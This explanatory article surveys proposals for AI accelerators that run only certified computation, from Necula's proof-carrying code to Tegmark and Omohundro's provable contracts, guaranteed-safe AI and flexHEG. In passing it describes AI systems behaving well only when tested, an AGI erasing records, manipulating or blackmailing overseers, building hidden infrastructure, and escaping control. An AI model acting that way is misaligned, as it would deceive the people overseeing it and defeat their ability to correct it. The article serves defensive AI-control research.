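# Proposals for AI hardware that runs only certified computation, from provable contracts to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

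## How a computer can demand a proof before it runs a program

Proof-gated compute is hardware that runs a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program meets a stated requirement. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed building checks of this kind into accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) used to train and run AI models. Today an accelerator runs whatever workload (program and data) its owner loads onto it. Under the strictest proposals, it would run only workloads that someone had shown to comply with agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. Governments or companies that distrust one another could then rely on the chips for some of the checking that inspectors would otherwise do.

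The proposals draw on older work in programming languages and hardware security. Programming-language researchers developed a way to attach a proof to a program, and hardware security researchers developed ways for a chip to sign records of its own activity and resist attempts to open it.

### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A formal specification is a requirement precise enough for a machine to check a proof that a program meets it. One example is "Every memory address that the program writes to lies between 5,000 and 5,015." Each term in that sentence is defined in terms of the machine, and the sentence is either true or false for any given program. "The program must not misbehave" is too vague to be a formal specification because "misbehave" has no such definition.

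A formal proof is a list of statements ending in the claim to be proved. Each statement either is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. A proof checker compares each step with the rules, which takes no insight. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites MetaMath, a system for formalised mathematics whose checker fits in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

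Finding a proof means searching through a very large number of candidates. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 50 symbols, and each further symbol multiplies the number by 100. The checker reads only the one string it receives. For general claims about programs, the search may never end, because the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case. It therefore makes sense for whoever wants to run the program to find the proof, and for the machine's owner to check it.

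### Necula's proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a security mechanism on that division of labour. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) starts with the problem of packet filters, small routines that applications often install to select the incoming network packets they need. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty or malicious filter there can corrupt everything else on the computer.

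The recipient, here the kernel's designer, first publishes a safety policy. The policy for packet filters had four rules: the filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, may jump only forwards in its own code (so it must finish), and may not alter certain reserved registers. Necula and Lee formalized such rules by describing an imaginary version of the processor that gets stuck whenever an instruction would read or write a forbidden address. A program is safe if this imaginary processor never gets stuck running it.

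The supplier writes the filter and derives a single logical formula from it, working backwards from the last instruction. If the formula is true, no run of the filter can break the policy. A theorem prover then searches for a proof. Necula and Lee's prover, which they called a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it could finish without the programmer's help. The supplier sends the code and proof together in one file. For the longest of the four filters, which had 47 instructions, the file was 1,024 bytes.

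When the kernel receives the code, it derives the formula again from that code, and the proof checker, about five pages of C, tests whether the enclosed proof establishes the formula. This took between 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds. If the proof passes, the kernel runs the filter at full speed with no further checks. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those under a standard method of the time, which interpreted and checked each instruction as the filter ran. For one filter, the time saved made up for the initial check after 1,200 packets, a little over a second of traffic on the researchers' network.

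Deriving the formula afresh also protects the kernel against tampered code. Anyone who alters the code in transit will almost certainly change the formula, so the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof does still fit, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Necula explained in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that the recipient has to trust only the checker and the soundness of the policy. Trusting the policy is a bigger assumption than it might seem, because the imaginary processor has to match the real one wherever it matters. Necula and Lee left the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts out of their imaginary processor, on the ground that a packet filter's memory safety does not depend on them.

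One remaining difficulty was that a proof can in principle grow exponentially with the size of the program, though none of the filters' proofs came near this. Loops, which the filters did not contain, were a more serious problem. AI training consists almost entirely of loops, and to certify one, the supplier must state an invariant, a fact that holds every time the loop repeats. Necula and Lee had to write theirs by hand for a checksum routine of only 39 instructions.

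### A worked example: counting operations

Suppose a rule allows a program at most 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and a supplier submits a program that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices 1,000 times. Each of the 4,096² entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. One matrix multiplication therefore takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 1.37 × 10¹¹, operations, and 1,000 take about 1.37 × 10¹⁴.

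This arithmetic can be turned into a proof in Necula's style by adding a counter to the imaginary processor. The counter goes up by one with every multiplication or addition, and the processor gets stuck if it passes 10¹⁵. The invariant is that after *k* repetitions the counter equals *k* × 2 × 4,096³. This holds at the start, when both sides are zero. If it holds after *k* repetitions, it also holds after *k* + 1, because each repetition performs 2 × 4,096³ operations whatever numbers the matrices contain. The loop stops at *k* = 1,000, so the counter never exceeds about 1.37 × 10¹⁴, and the checker accepts the proof.

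If the number of repetitions rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the total is 1.37 × 10¹⁵, so the claim is false and has no valid proof. Sending the old proof with the new program does not help, because the checker uses the new program's formula. The claim is true for up to 7,275 repetitions.

A limit is harder to prove for a program that repeats "until the error is small enough", because the number of repetitions depends on the data. The supplier may be unable to prove any limit, even if the program would stop after fifty repetitions. A rejection therefore shows only that a proof is missing, and the program might still obey the rule. Necula and Lee's general remedy was to add a check to the program. For example, a line that ends the loop after 7,000 repetitions makes the limit provable for any data.

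Necula and Lee left limits on resource use to later work. Crary and Weirich (2000), in *Resource Bound Certification*, designed a system of types, annotations that a machine can check automatically, for bounds on quantities such as running time. Gilmore and Prowse, in *Proof-carrying Bytecode*, built a prototype in which a Java program arrives with a proof of its resource consumption, and the recipient's computer blocks the program if that consumption exceeds what local policy allows. The alternative is to monitor a program and stop it at the limit, but Aspinall et al. objected that this wastes the resources already used and forces programmers to plan for recovery. They had handheld devices and smart cards in mind. AI hardware is much faster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the speed of Nvidia's H100 accelerator as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit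 operations per second, which would use up the budget in the example in half a second.

The proof does not show what the results will be used for. The matrices might hold weather readings, part of a language model, or part of a model that designs toxins, and the operation count and the proof would be the same in each case. Petrie and Aarne describe the same problem in hardware, where each accelerator in a large training run, viewed alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications.

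Each proof also covers only one program. Ten programs of 1,000 repetitions would each pass, and together they would use 1.37 × 10¹⁵ operations. To limit the total, the device needs a trustworthy record of what it has already run.

### Proofs, signatures and measurements

Such a record is a different kind of evidence from a proof, and the proposals mix the two with a third kind, the signature of some authority. Tegmark and Omohundro, for example, list cryptographic signatures, proofs attached to code, and zero-knowledge proofs (which establish a statement without disclosing anything else) together as things that secure hardware might check. A workload that a proposal calls "certified" may therefore come with any of these kinds of evidence.

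A proof about a program shows that the program's text meets a specification. The proof is available before the program runs, and it doesn't matter who wrote it.

A signature connects the program to a person or an office. The signer uses a private key to compute a number from the program, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key produced it. Many devices already use signatures in Secure Boot, where a chip runs only firmware, its low-level software, that the manufacturer has signed. But if a regulator signs the 10,000-repetition program by mistake, the signature is still valid. Necula and Lee objected in 1996 that an unsafe program can be signed as easily as a safe one. Necula added that even trusted people make errors and occasionally act with malice. One advantage of signatures over proofs is that a human signer can consider things that nobody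 knows how to formalise, including what a model is for.

A measurement records what happened when a program ran. For example, an accelerator's performance counter registers 1.37 × 10¹⁴ operations, and the device signs that figure with its own key. Measurements work for loops that nobody could analyse in advance, and a device can add them up across runs. But they are available only during or after a run, and they are only as reliable as the sensor that produces them and the key that signs them. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining independent sources, such as memory contents, network traffic and power draw, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them.

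### Attestation, keys and tamper response

Attestation is a device's signed statement about its own identity, software or activity. Typically, the device computes and signs a short fingerprint of the software as it loads, and a remote party compares this with the fingerprint of software it has approved. Petrie and Aarne describe how the company EQTY Lab extends this to AI training. Keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software first loaded, another key signs the code and data loaded later, and an auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures. This identifies what ran, but an auditor or a proof must establish whether it obeyed a rule. The chip's owner can also still run other software without attestation.

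All of this fails if someone copies the key, because they could then sign false statements from any computer. Manufacturers therefore keep such keys in protected hardware memory. Another option is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that measures tiny irregularities in its own material and computes the key from them each time it is needed. Designers could build one into the wall of a chip's casing, so that drilling through the wall would change the measurements and destroy the key.

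A casing of this kind is called a secure enclosure. Some enclosures are tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves marks an inspector can find later. Tamper-responsive enclosures contain sensors, such as a conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes when someone cuts it, and they act at once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an enclosure that responds by wiping the chip's secrets, including its signing key, and can also blow a large number of microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for claims about what a chip has done, whereas a guarantee about what it will do requires that the chip stop working before an attacker can bypass the rules.

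### The four proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro made the first of these proposals in 2023. Their "provable contracts" are secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it complies with a formal specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sought proofs about a program's effects instead of the program itself, using a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a checkable bound on harm. In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* and an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, proposed adding a tamper-protected mechanism to AI chips that checks computations against rules which several parties can set and update. Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors broadened that idea in a series of three reports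 in April 2025. The reports describe a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor beside the accelerator, which verifies claims about the chip's use and enforces rules only if someone configures it to do so.

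## Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts, 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro want engineers to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of thinking, and to treat it as an adversary. The AGI might be hostile or controlled by hostile people, and either way it would probably be as good at breaking into computers as the best human hackers. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Omohundro runs the research organisation Beneficial AI Research.

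Their defence relies on the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement in a sound system of logic. If secure hardware ran a proof checker before any dangerous machine could act, nobody would have to trust the AI that proposed the action.

### Where the idea came from

Omohundro had argued for machine-checked safety ten years earlier. In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), he predicted that military and economic pressure would produce autonomous systems that act more or less rationally. He argued that unless their designers took great care, such systems would try to protect themselves, acquire resources, copy themselves and become more efficient.

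His remedy was to begin with limited systems under proven constraints. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), an excerpt he posted from the same paper, lists four such constraints. The system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that preserve these constraints. All four concern the computer itself, so an engineer could state them without first defining harm.

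Omohundro recognised that a theorem about a machine holds only for a model of it, and that a system trying to escape will look for places where the two differ. He cited an attack in which one virtual machine recovered a decryption key from another on the same computer by observing their shared instruction cache. He therefore wanted designers to give AI systems goals that favour the constraints, as well as proving that the constraints hold. The 2023 proposal does not rely on such goals when checking a proof, because a proof's validity does not depend on its author's goals.

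For the longer term, Omohundro proposed developing AI in stages. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) compares the process to building a stone arch, which is unstable until complete and so needs a wooden form underneath. Engineers would first build limited systems that they could prove safe, then use them to design more capable successors and to find proofs that those successors are safe. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he called for a whole stack of verified hardware, operating systems, networks and software.

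Tegmark came to the subject because neural networks work well but nobody understands them. In 2018 he gave a plenary talk called "Intelligible Intelligence" at an AI conference in Stockholm. According to an attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), he argued that AI we do not understand is hard to trust and that understanding it better would make it easier to steer. *MIT professor to speak on AI at HBKU tomorrow*, a Gulf Times announcement of a talk in Qatar also called "Intelligible Intelligence", adds that his group was looking for systems simpler than neural networks and just as powerful. He had some reason to expect that such systems exist. According to the Stockholm notes, he thought that a tiny, fairly simple subset of all mathematical functions governs the universe, which would explain why networks can learn them. If so, what a network has learned might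 also fit into a program short enough to reason about.

### Five terms and how they fit together

The 2023 paper joins these two lines of work with five definitions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | A system of hardware, software, social arrangements or a mixture that provably meets a formal specification | Any of the systems below |
| Proof-carrying code | Software that supplies a proof that it meets a formal specification | A program with a proof that it never leaks a password |
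| Provably compliant hardware | Hardware that provably meets a formal specification | A lock that opens for the correct key and for nothing else |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it permits an action | A control unit in a drone or a DNA synthesiser |
| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create or change other provable contracts | Voting rules for amending a contract |

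For an accelerator, the definitions amount to building Necula's scheme into the chip. If the specification caps each program at 10¹⁵ operations, the accelerator's provable contract lets the matrix program from the earlier example run because it comes with a proof that it stays within that limit. A program without a valid proof never starts. Developers can build large programs from subroutines that each carry their own proof.

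A meta-contract governs the cap. It might set the voting rules for raising or lowering the cap, or require every contract to respect local law. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values. Those values are much harder to specify than a cap on operations, and many critics doubt that anyone can write the specifications that lie between the two.

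A provable contract prevents a prohibited computation from running, whereas ordinary regulation punishes a violation afterwards, and a company may gamble that nobody will notice. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the chip's rule to a law of nature, in that software could no more break it than an engineer could build a perpetual motion machine. The comparison holds only if the physical chip behaves like the chip described in the proof.

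### Who writes the code and who writes the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a three-step path. First, AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms. AI then turns these into proof-carrying code. Finally, industry adopts a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only such code, with stricter requirements where the risk is greater.

Producing proof-carrying code involves four tasks: finding an algorithm, writing the specification, writing code to meet it, and proving that the code meets it. People have traditionally done all four. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specification, with AI helping to look for omissions, and have AI do the other three tasks. People would also write the proof checker, but they would not need to follow the proofs.

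Machine learning already beats hand-written algorithms at tasks such as translation, but it produces networks that nobody can read. Writing and proving the code was the harder part in 2023. Programmers had written a fully proven operating-system kernel, seL4, but only with enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make such work routine because searching for a proof resembles searching for a winning line in chess or Go. They cited progress in proving theorems in MetaMath, the system with the very short checker. OpenAI's prover had found proofs for 56.5 per cent of them in 2020, and Meta's for 82.6 per cent in 2022.

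Tegmark and Omohundro also expected provers to benefit from breaking problems up. If a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search must check up to 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. If the prover first splits the problem into two lemmas of 20 choices each, it must check only up to 2 × 2²⁰, about two million. Good programmers already divide their programs into parts and have an informal argument for why each part works, so a prover could often split the proof along the same lines.

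This forecast has held up better for mathematics than for software. In *Regulating AGI* (November 2025), Omohundro cited a prover that solved 92.2 per cent of a standard set of formal problems, but acknowledged that AI systems for generating verified code were not yet good enough to affect the software industry.

Tegmark and Omohundro made a prediction they called controversial, that powerful deployed systems would not be neural networks. They thought networks were too messy inside for formal verification and that there was little reason to keep them after training. A network learns well because small changes in its parameters produce small changes in its output, so training can improve it gradually. A search through all possible Python programs can't make gradual improvements in this way. But once training has found a good algorithm, the network is only one of many ways to run it in parallel,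 and ordinary code could run as fast on the same accelerators.

The algorithm must still be extracted from the network. An AI might write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes down how objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro worried that only an AGI could do this, and that by then it might be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the trained network and extract its algorithms. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks.

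Their argument about speed is reasonable if someone already has the equivalent code, but it gives much less reason to believe that equivalent code of a manageable size exists for a large language model. They cited evidence that older methods beat neural networks at low-dimensional interpolation, which means filling in the values of a function of a few variables. That task is far simpler than writing or translating text.

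McCluskey (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a mostly sympathetic review, also noted that training a network requires running it, long before anyone can extract code from it or prove anything about it. Accelerators that run only proven programs therefore seem unable to train the networks that are supposed to discover the algorithms. McCluskey suggested that developers might have to prove that no information about the network could leave the training run except through the verification process. They would then be unable to experiment with a network to learn why its safety proof had failed. He still saw "something like a 50% chance" that the strategy would significantly reduce AI risk if the world coordinated to require it.

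### A terrorist attack, drug approval and the cost of checking

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the proposal with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a deadly virus and work out how to make it. The group hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA and assemble the virus, releases it over a crowded area from AI-controlled drones, and spreads its message with AI accounts on social media.

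Provable contracts would obstruct each part of this plan. Chip factories would sell only GPUs that check proofs, and GPUs in data centres would not run AI programs without a safety certificate. A certified design program would produce only designs provably safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would require a proof of safety before operating, and the social media accounts would need proof that a human was behind them.

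The attackers would have to defeat several of these checks, so one working check might be enough to stop them. Some checks are weaker than others, though. The one on social media comes after the virus is out, the group could spread a virus without drones, and the check at the chip factory does nothing about GPUs already in use. The check on the synthesiser is harder to avoid because the group needs the DNA. This fits the order Tegmark and Omohundro propose, which is to secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, then GPUs and the factories and supply chains behind them. They add that controlling the chips could also limit how fast frontier AI advances.

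They compare the resulting policy to drug approval. A company must convince experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it, which gives the industry a reason to pay for clinical trials. AI developers would likewise have to show that a potentially harmful system met standards agreed by society. Makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to make it refuse code without the required proof, so enforcement would be automatic.

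The comparison works for incentives but less well for evidence. The FDA's experts weigh statistical results from trials and can approve a drug without a complete theory of how it affects the body, whereas a proof checker can only check whether a proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the closest equivalent of a clinical trial, testing an AI for dangerous behaviour, insufficient on its own because tests can reveal problems but cannot show that there are none, a standard that would keep every drug off the market.

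To limit the slowdown from checking proofs, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could record which proofs it has already checked, so that each program would need checking only on its first run. For a program that runs millions of times, the checking time per run becomes negligible. Necula and Lee's packet filters similarly soon saved enough time to offset their initial check. A revised program still needs a new proof, as does an old program if a meta-contract tightens the specification.

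### The challenge problems

The paper ends with 13 unsolved research problems. On the software side, Tegmark and Omohundro asked for fully automatic verification and a large database of programs with their specifications and proofs. They also wanted test cases for interpretability, such as a network trained on sorted lists from which researchers would have to recover the sorting algorithm.

The hardware problems were more basic, because provably compliant hardware did not yet have a formal framework like the one for software. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested treating any device, from a lock to a DNA synthesiser, as an approximate computation and proving a limit on the error. They also wanted sensors reliable enough to use in proofs, and proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They noted that an attacker could exploit a tamper response just to disable machines.

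Tegmark and Omohundro warned that technical safety work would not be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captured its own government.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggested applications much more modest than a proof that an AI is harmless. "Mortal" AI would stop working after an expiry date, and "geofenced" AI would run only in permitted places. "Throttled" AI would need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the project down by issuing no more.

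These rules are the most convincing part of the proposal for AI chips because none of them requires a definition of harm. They also make little use of the proposal's methods for proving properties of programs. The chip relies instead on a clock, a location sensor or a token from an authority, which are measurements and signatures in the sense of the previous section. Proofs would help mainly to show that the chip's design always enforces the rule.

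### Is it the only path?

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in their subtitle. Their argument that there is no other path begins with Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem.

The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some". A set of axioms may describe many mathematical structures, called its models. Gödel showed that any statement true in every model can be proved from the axioms. So a statement with no proof is false in at least one model.

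A computer has a finite number of states, so axioms can list all of them along with every permitted step from one to another. Every model of those axioms is then an exact copy of the computer. If "this computer never enters a forbidden state" has no proof from the axioms, it is false in one of these models, so the computer itself can enter a forbidden state. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the whole numbers, because Gödel's better-known incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements about them have no proof from a given set of axioms. Such statements are false in other structures that satisfy the same axioms.

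The same conclusion follows without Gödel. A checker can list the computer's initial states, then keep adding every state that can follow one already on the list until no new ones appear. If a forbidden state turns up, the steps leading to it form a violating run. Otherwise, the completed list is a proof of safety.

Tegmark and Omohundro then argue that a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find the violating run, and that a malicious one will exploit it. They add that the proof should be explicit, because without one people have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

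The list of states, however, can be extremely long. A device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An accelerator has hundreds of billions of bits. Many programs have much shorter proofs, such as the loop invariant in the matrix example, but the theorem does not guarantee one. If engineers search for a proof and fail, they still do not know whether a violating run exists. McCluskey pointed out that the argument works if the specified properties are exactly the ones we need and the search has unlimited computing power. If the specification is stricter than necessary, the system may be safe even when no proof exists.

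A related objection is that no algorithm can verify every program. In a discussion of the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems that are easy to verify. This is a good defence of proof-gated hardware. A chip that accepts only programs with short proofs will reject some harmless ones, which makes it less useful without reducing its safety. Its safety depends on the logic being sound (whatever has a proof is true), but does not require it to be complete (whatever is true has a proof). The claim that there is no other path does require completeness, and a system with no short proof could still be safe.

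The other weak step is inferring that an AGI is likely to find a violating run because one exists. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Suppose a computer unlocks only for a random 256-bit key. A proof can show that it never unlocks for any other key. But the stronger statement, that nobody gets in without having received the key, is false because an intruder could guess the key, so by the argument from completeness it has no proof.

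Each guess has a chance of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, of being right, so the chance of success after *q* guesses is at most *q* × 2⁻²⁵⁶. An intruder who made 10¹⁸ guesses every second for ten billion years would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴². A superintelligent intruder would have no better odds, because a random key contains no pattern to discover. The computer is therefore safe from guessing in practice, even though a violating run is possible.

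Here, someone can prove only a limit on the probability. Tegmark and Omohundro seem to accept this elsewhere in the paper, since one of their challenge problems is to prove that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits. Omohundro had already written in 2013 that physical systems allow only probabilistic constraints, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory. The limit in the example also covers only guessing, and an intruder might instead steal the key or break the cryptography that uses it. Nearly all practical cryptography, including the signatures that a provable contract might check, depends on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve.

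A narrower version of the argument still holds when probabilities are included, because anyone who wants a guarantee against an adversary of unknown ability needs a proof, perhaps that the probability of failure is very low. This is nearly true by definition, and it does not show that methods offering something weaker will fail. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that, with human survival at stake, people who favour other methods should explain how they guarantee success. Whether that demand is fair depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is and whether guarantees will be available in time.

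### Omohundro's restatement in 2025

In *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro presents provable contracts as an alternative to liability law. People harmed by a product can sue its maker, which gives the maker a reason to make it safe. Omohundro thinks this can work for today's AI but not for AGI. A court has to know which system caused the harm and where it came from, but an AGI could erase the records or make an attack look like someone else's. Anyone can also download and modify open models, and he cites Meta's figure of more than a billion downloads of its Llama models.

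He does not want humans to approve each action either, because they are too slow and an AGI could manipulate, bribe or blackmail them. He proposes that people decide the rules beforehand and write them in a formal language such as Lean, which mathematicians use for machine-checked proofs. To act, an AI or a person submits the proposed action to the contract with a proof that it follows the rules.

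The 2023 paper already said that even an inscrutable AI could supply proofs for its recommended actions, but it mainly envisioned that the only AGI anyone deployed would consist of proof-carrying code. In the 2025 essay, the AGI can be untrusted and run on untrusted hardware in an untrusted country. For example, if a contract requires the factors of 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying, no matter what system produced it.

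In this version, developers no longer have to turn neural networks into readable code, and they can train new networks on ordinary accelerators. The contract can run on a blockchain, a record kept jointly by many computers, so only some of the hardware has to be trustworthy. Omohundro also makes more use of zero-knowledge proof systems, which can compress a long proof into a short certificate. Other certificates could show that a program ran correctly or that a model was trained on a particular dataset.

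One new difficulty is that caching helps much less. An operating system can store its approval of a program and reuse it, but an AGI that keeps proposing new actions must keep finding new proofs, fast enough for the actions to be useful. The proposal depends on AGI being superhuman at finding proofs quickly.

The protection also now depends on where the contracts are. Omohundro reasons that models generally cause harm through what they do in the world, and seldom just by running. If so, an accelerator could run any program, as long as contracts guarded everything dangerous that the program might reach. In the earlier discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge" and replied that his long-term designs would require all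 AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, which raises the question of who would control it. He also still wanted provable protection for AI chips, so that people could put hard limits on AI's computing power and its ability to copy itself.

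## Guaranteed-safe AI: proving bounds on what an AI system does, 2024

A contract that guards a DNA synthesiser must account for what the DNA would do in a human body, and a proof about a program's text can't show that. Dalrymple and colleagues addressed this problem in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in May 2024. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee about its effects, derived from a mathematical model of its surroundings.

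"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for proven bounds because testing alone gives too little assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers might drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. An AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

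Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is imperfect because bridge engineers do not usually face an opponent who looks for gaps in their theory.

### The three parts

Suppose an AI controls part of an electricity grid, and the operator wants to keep the load on one power line below its limit.

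The world model predicts the effects of each of the AI's actions. It takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the AI will observe. It returns a set because the modeller may know only a range for each probability. For example, a crude model of the power line might assume that in the next five minutes the load has at most a 25 per cent chance of rising by one step, and otherwise falls by one step. For human behaviour, the modeller can list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the system to be safe in every case.

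The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a world model and a policy, the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. For the power line, the number could be the probability that the load ever reaches the limit, and the operator might accept anything below 10⁻⁴. The specification can refer only to things the world model represents, so here the model must include line loads. Dalrymple and colleagues think collective deliberation should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

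The verifier receives the policy, the model and the specification, and calculates or estimates the number. If the result is in the permitted range, the system meets the definition of guaranteed safe. The policy can still be a neural network that nobody understands.

### How a certificate can limit a probability

No verifier could simulate every future of a power grid, but a well-chosen formula can make this unnecessary. Let *d* be the number of steps between the current load and the limit, and give each state the score 3⁻ᵈ. When the load reaches the limit, *d* is 0 and the score is 1. Otherwise, the load moves one step closer with a probability of at most 1/4, so the expected score after the next step is at most

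¼ × 3⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ + ¾ × 3⁻⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ = 3⁻ᵈ.

The score therefore does not rise on average. Since it equals 1 whenever the load reaches the limit, the probability of ever reaching the limit cannot exceed the starting score. From ten steps away, the starting score is 3⁻¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the operator's 10⁻⁴. Finding such a formula for a real grid could be extremely hard, but a checker only has to confirm that the score is 1 at the limit and never rises on average.

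The proof guarantees the bound only if the model is accurate. If the load rises 40 per cent of the time instead of the 25 per cent the model assumes, the proof is still valid, but the probability of reaching the limit is about 1.7 per cent, a thousand times the bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors with a simple formula. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step takes five minutes, the allowance for model error is about 0.03 per cent over a day and 10 per cent over a year. Both figures are far larger than the certificate's 0.0017 per cent, so a tighter proof would barely improve the overall guarantee.

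One of their remedies is to deploy a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Meanwhile, software can compare incoming observations with the model and disable the AI if the two diverge. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated plan to escape control would also need accurate predictions, although it would have to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier must cover all plans.

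### Degrees of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Weakest levels | Middle levels | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data; 1: a black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, which people can test against their own; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics; 5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
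| Safety specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: a pool of human judges; 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 4: formal logic in which neural networks define some concepts; 5: formal parts that AI writes and people audit | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything that people might want in any context |
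| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: increasingly systematic tests; 4–5: automated searches for inputs that cause failures | 6–7: methods that would cover every input if they ran for ever | 8: the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time; 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

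Necula and Lee's packet filters come close to the highest level of world model because their proofs hold for any packet, though the proofs still depend on a model of the processor. A model at this level suits sensors and other engineered parts. Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect the same rigour for social phenomena and allow one system to combine several levels. The combination matters because even a perfect proof based on a black-box simulator would establish only how the AI behaves in the simulator.

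"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes a verifier at level 8 or above as necessary for a strong guarantee. For formal proofs, level 9 is enough, because people need to understand only the short program that checks the proof. The paper's definition of "guaranteed safe" is looser. When no proof is available, it also allows an estimated bound that would become correct with unlimited computing time but could be wrong when someone relies on it. The term therefore covers a wide range of assurance, and a claim that a system is guaranteed safe means little unless the level of each part is known.

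Engineers already routinely write specifications for limited tasks, such as requiring that a robot avoid collisions or that a controller keep a machine within a safe region. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates give different answers.

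### From programs on a chip to behaviour in the world

Hardware has a small part in the 2024 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues list Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal among seven central examples of their approach. A paragraph on specifications describes the proposal's hierarchy of proven components, from sensors and processors up to complete systems. The hierarchy starts with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware those systems run on.

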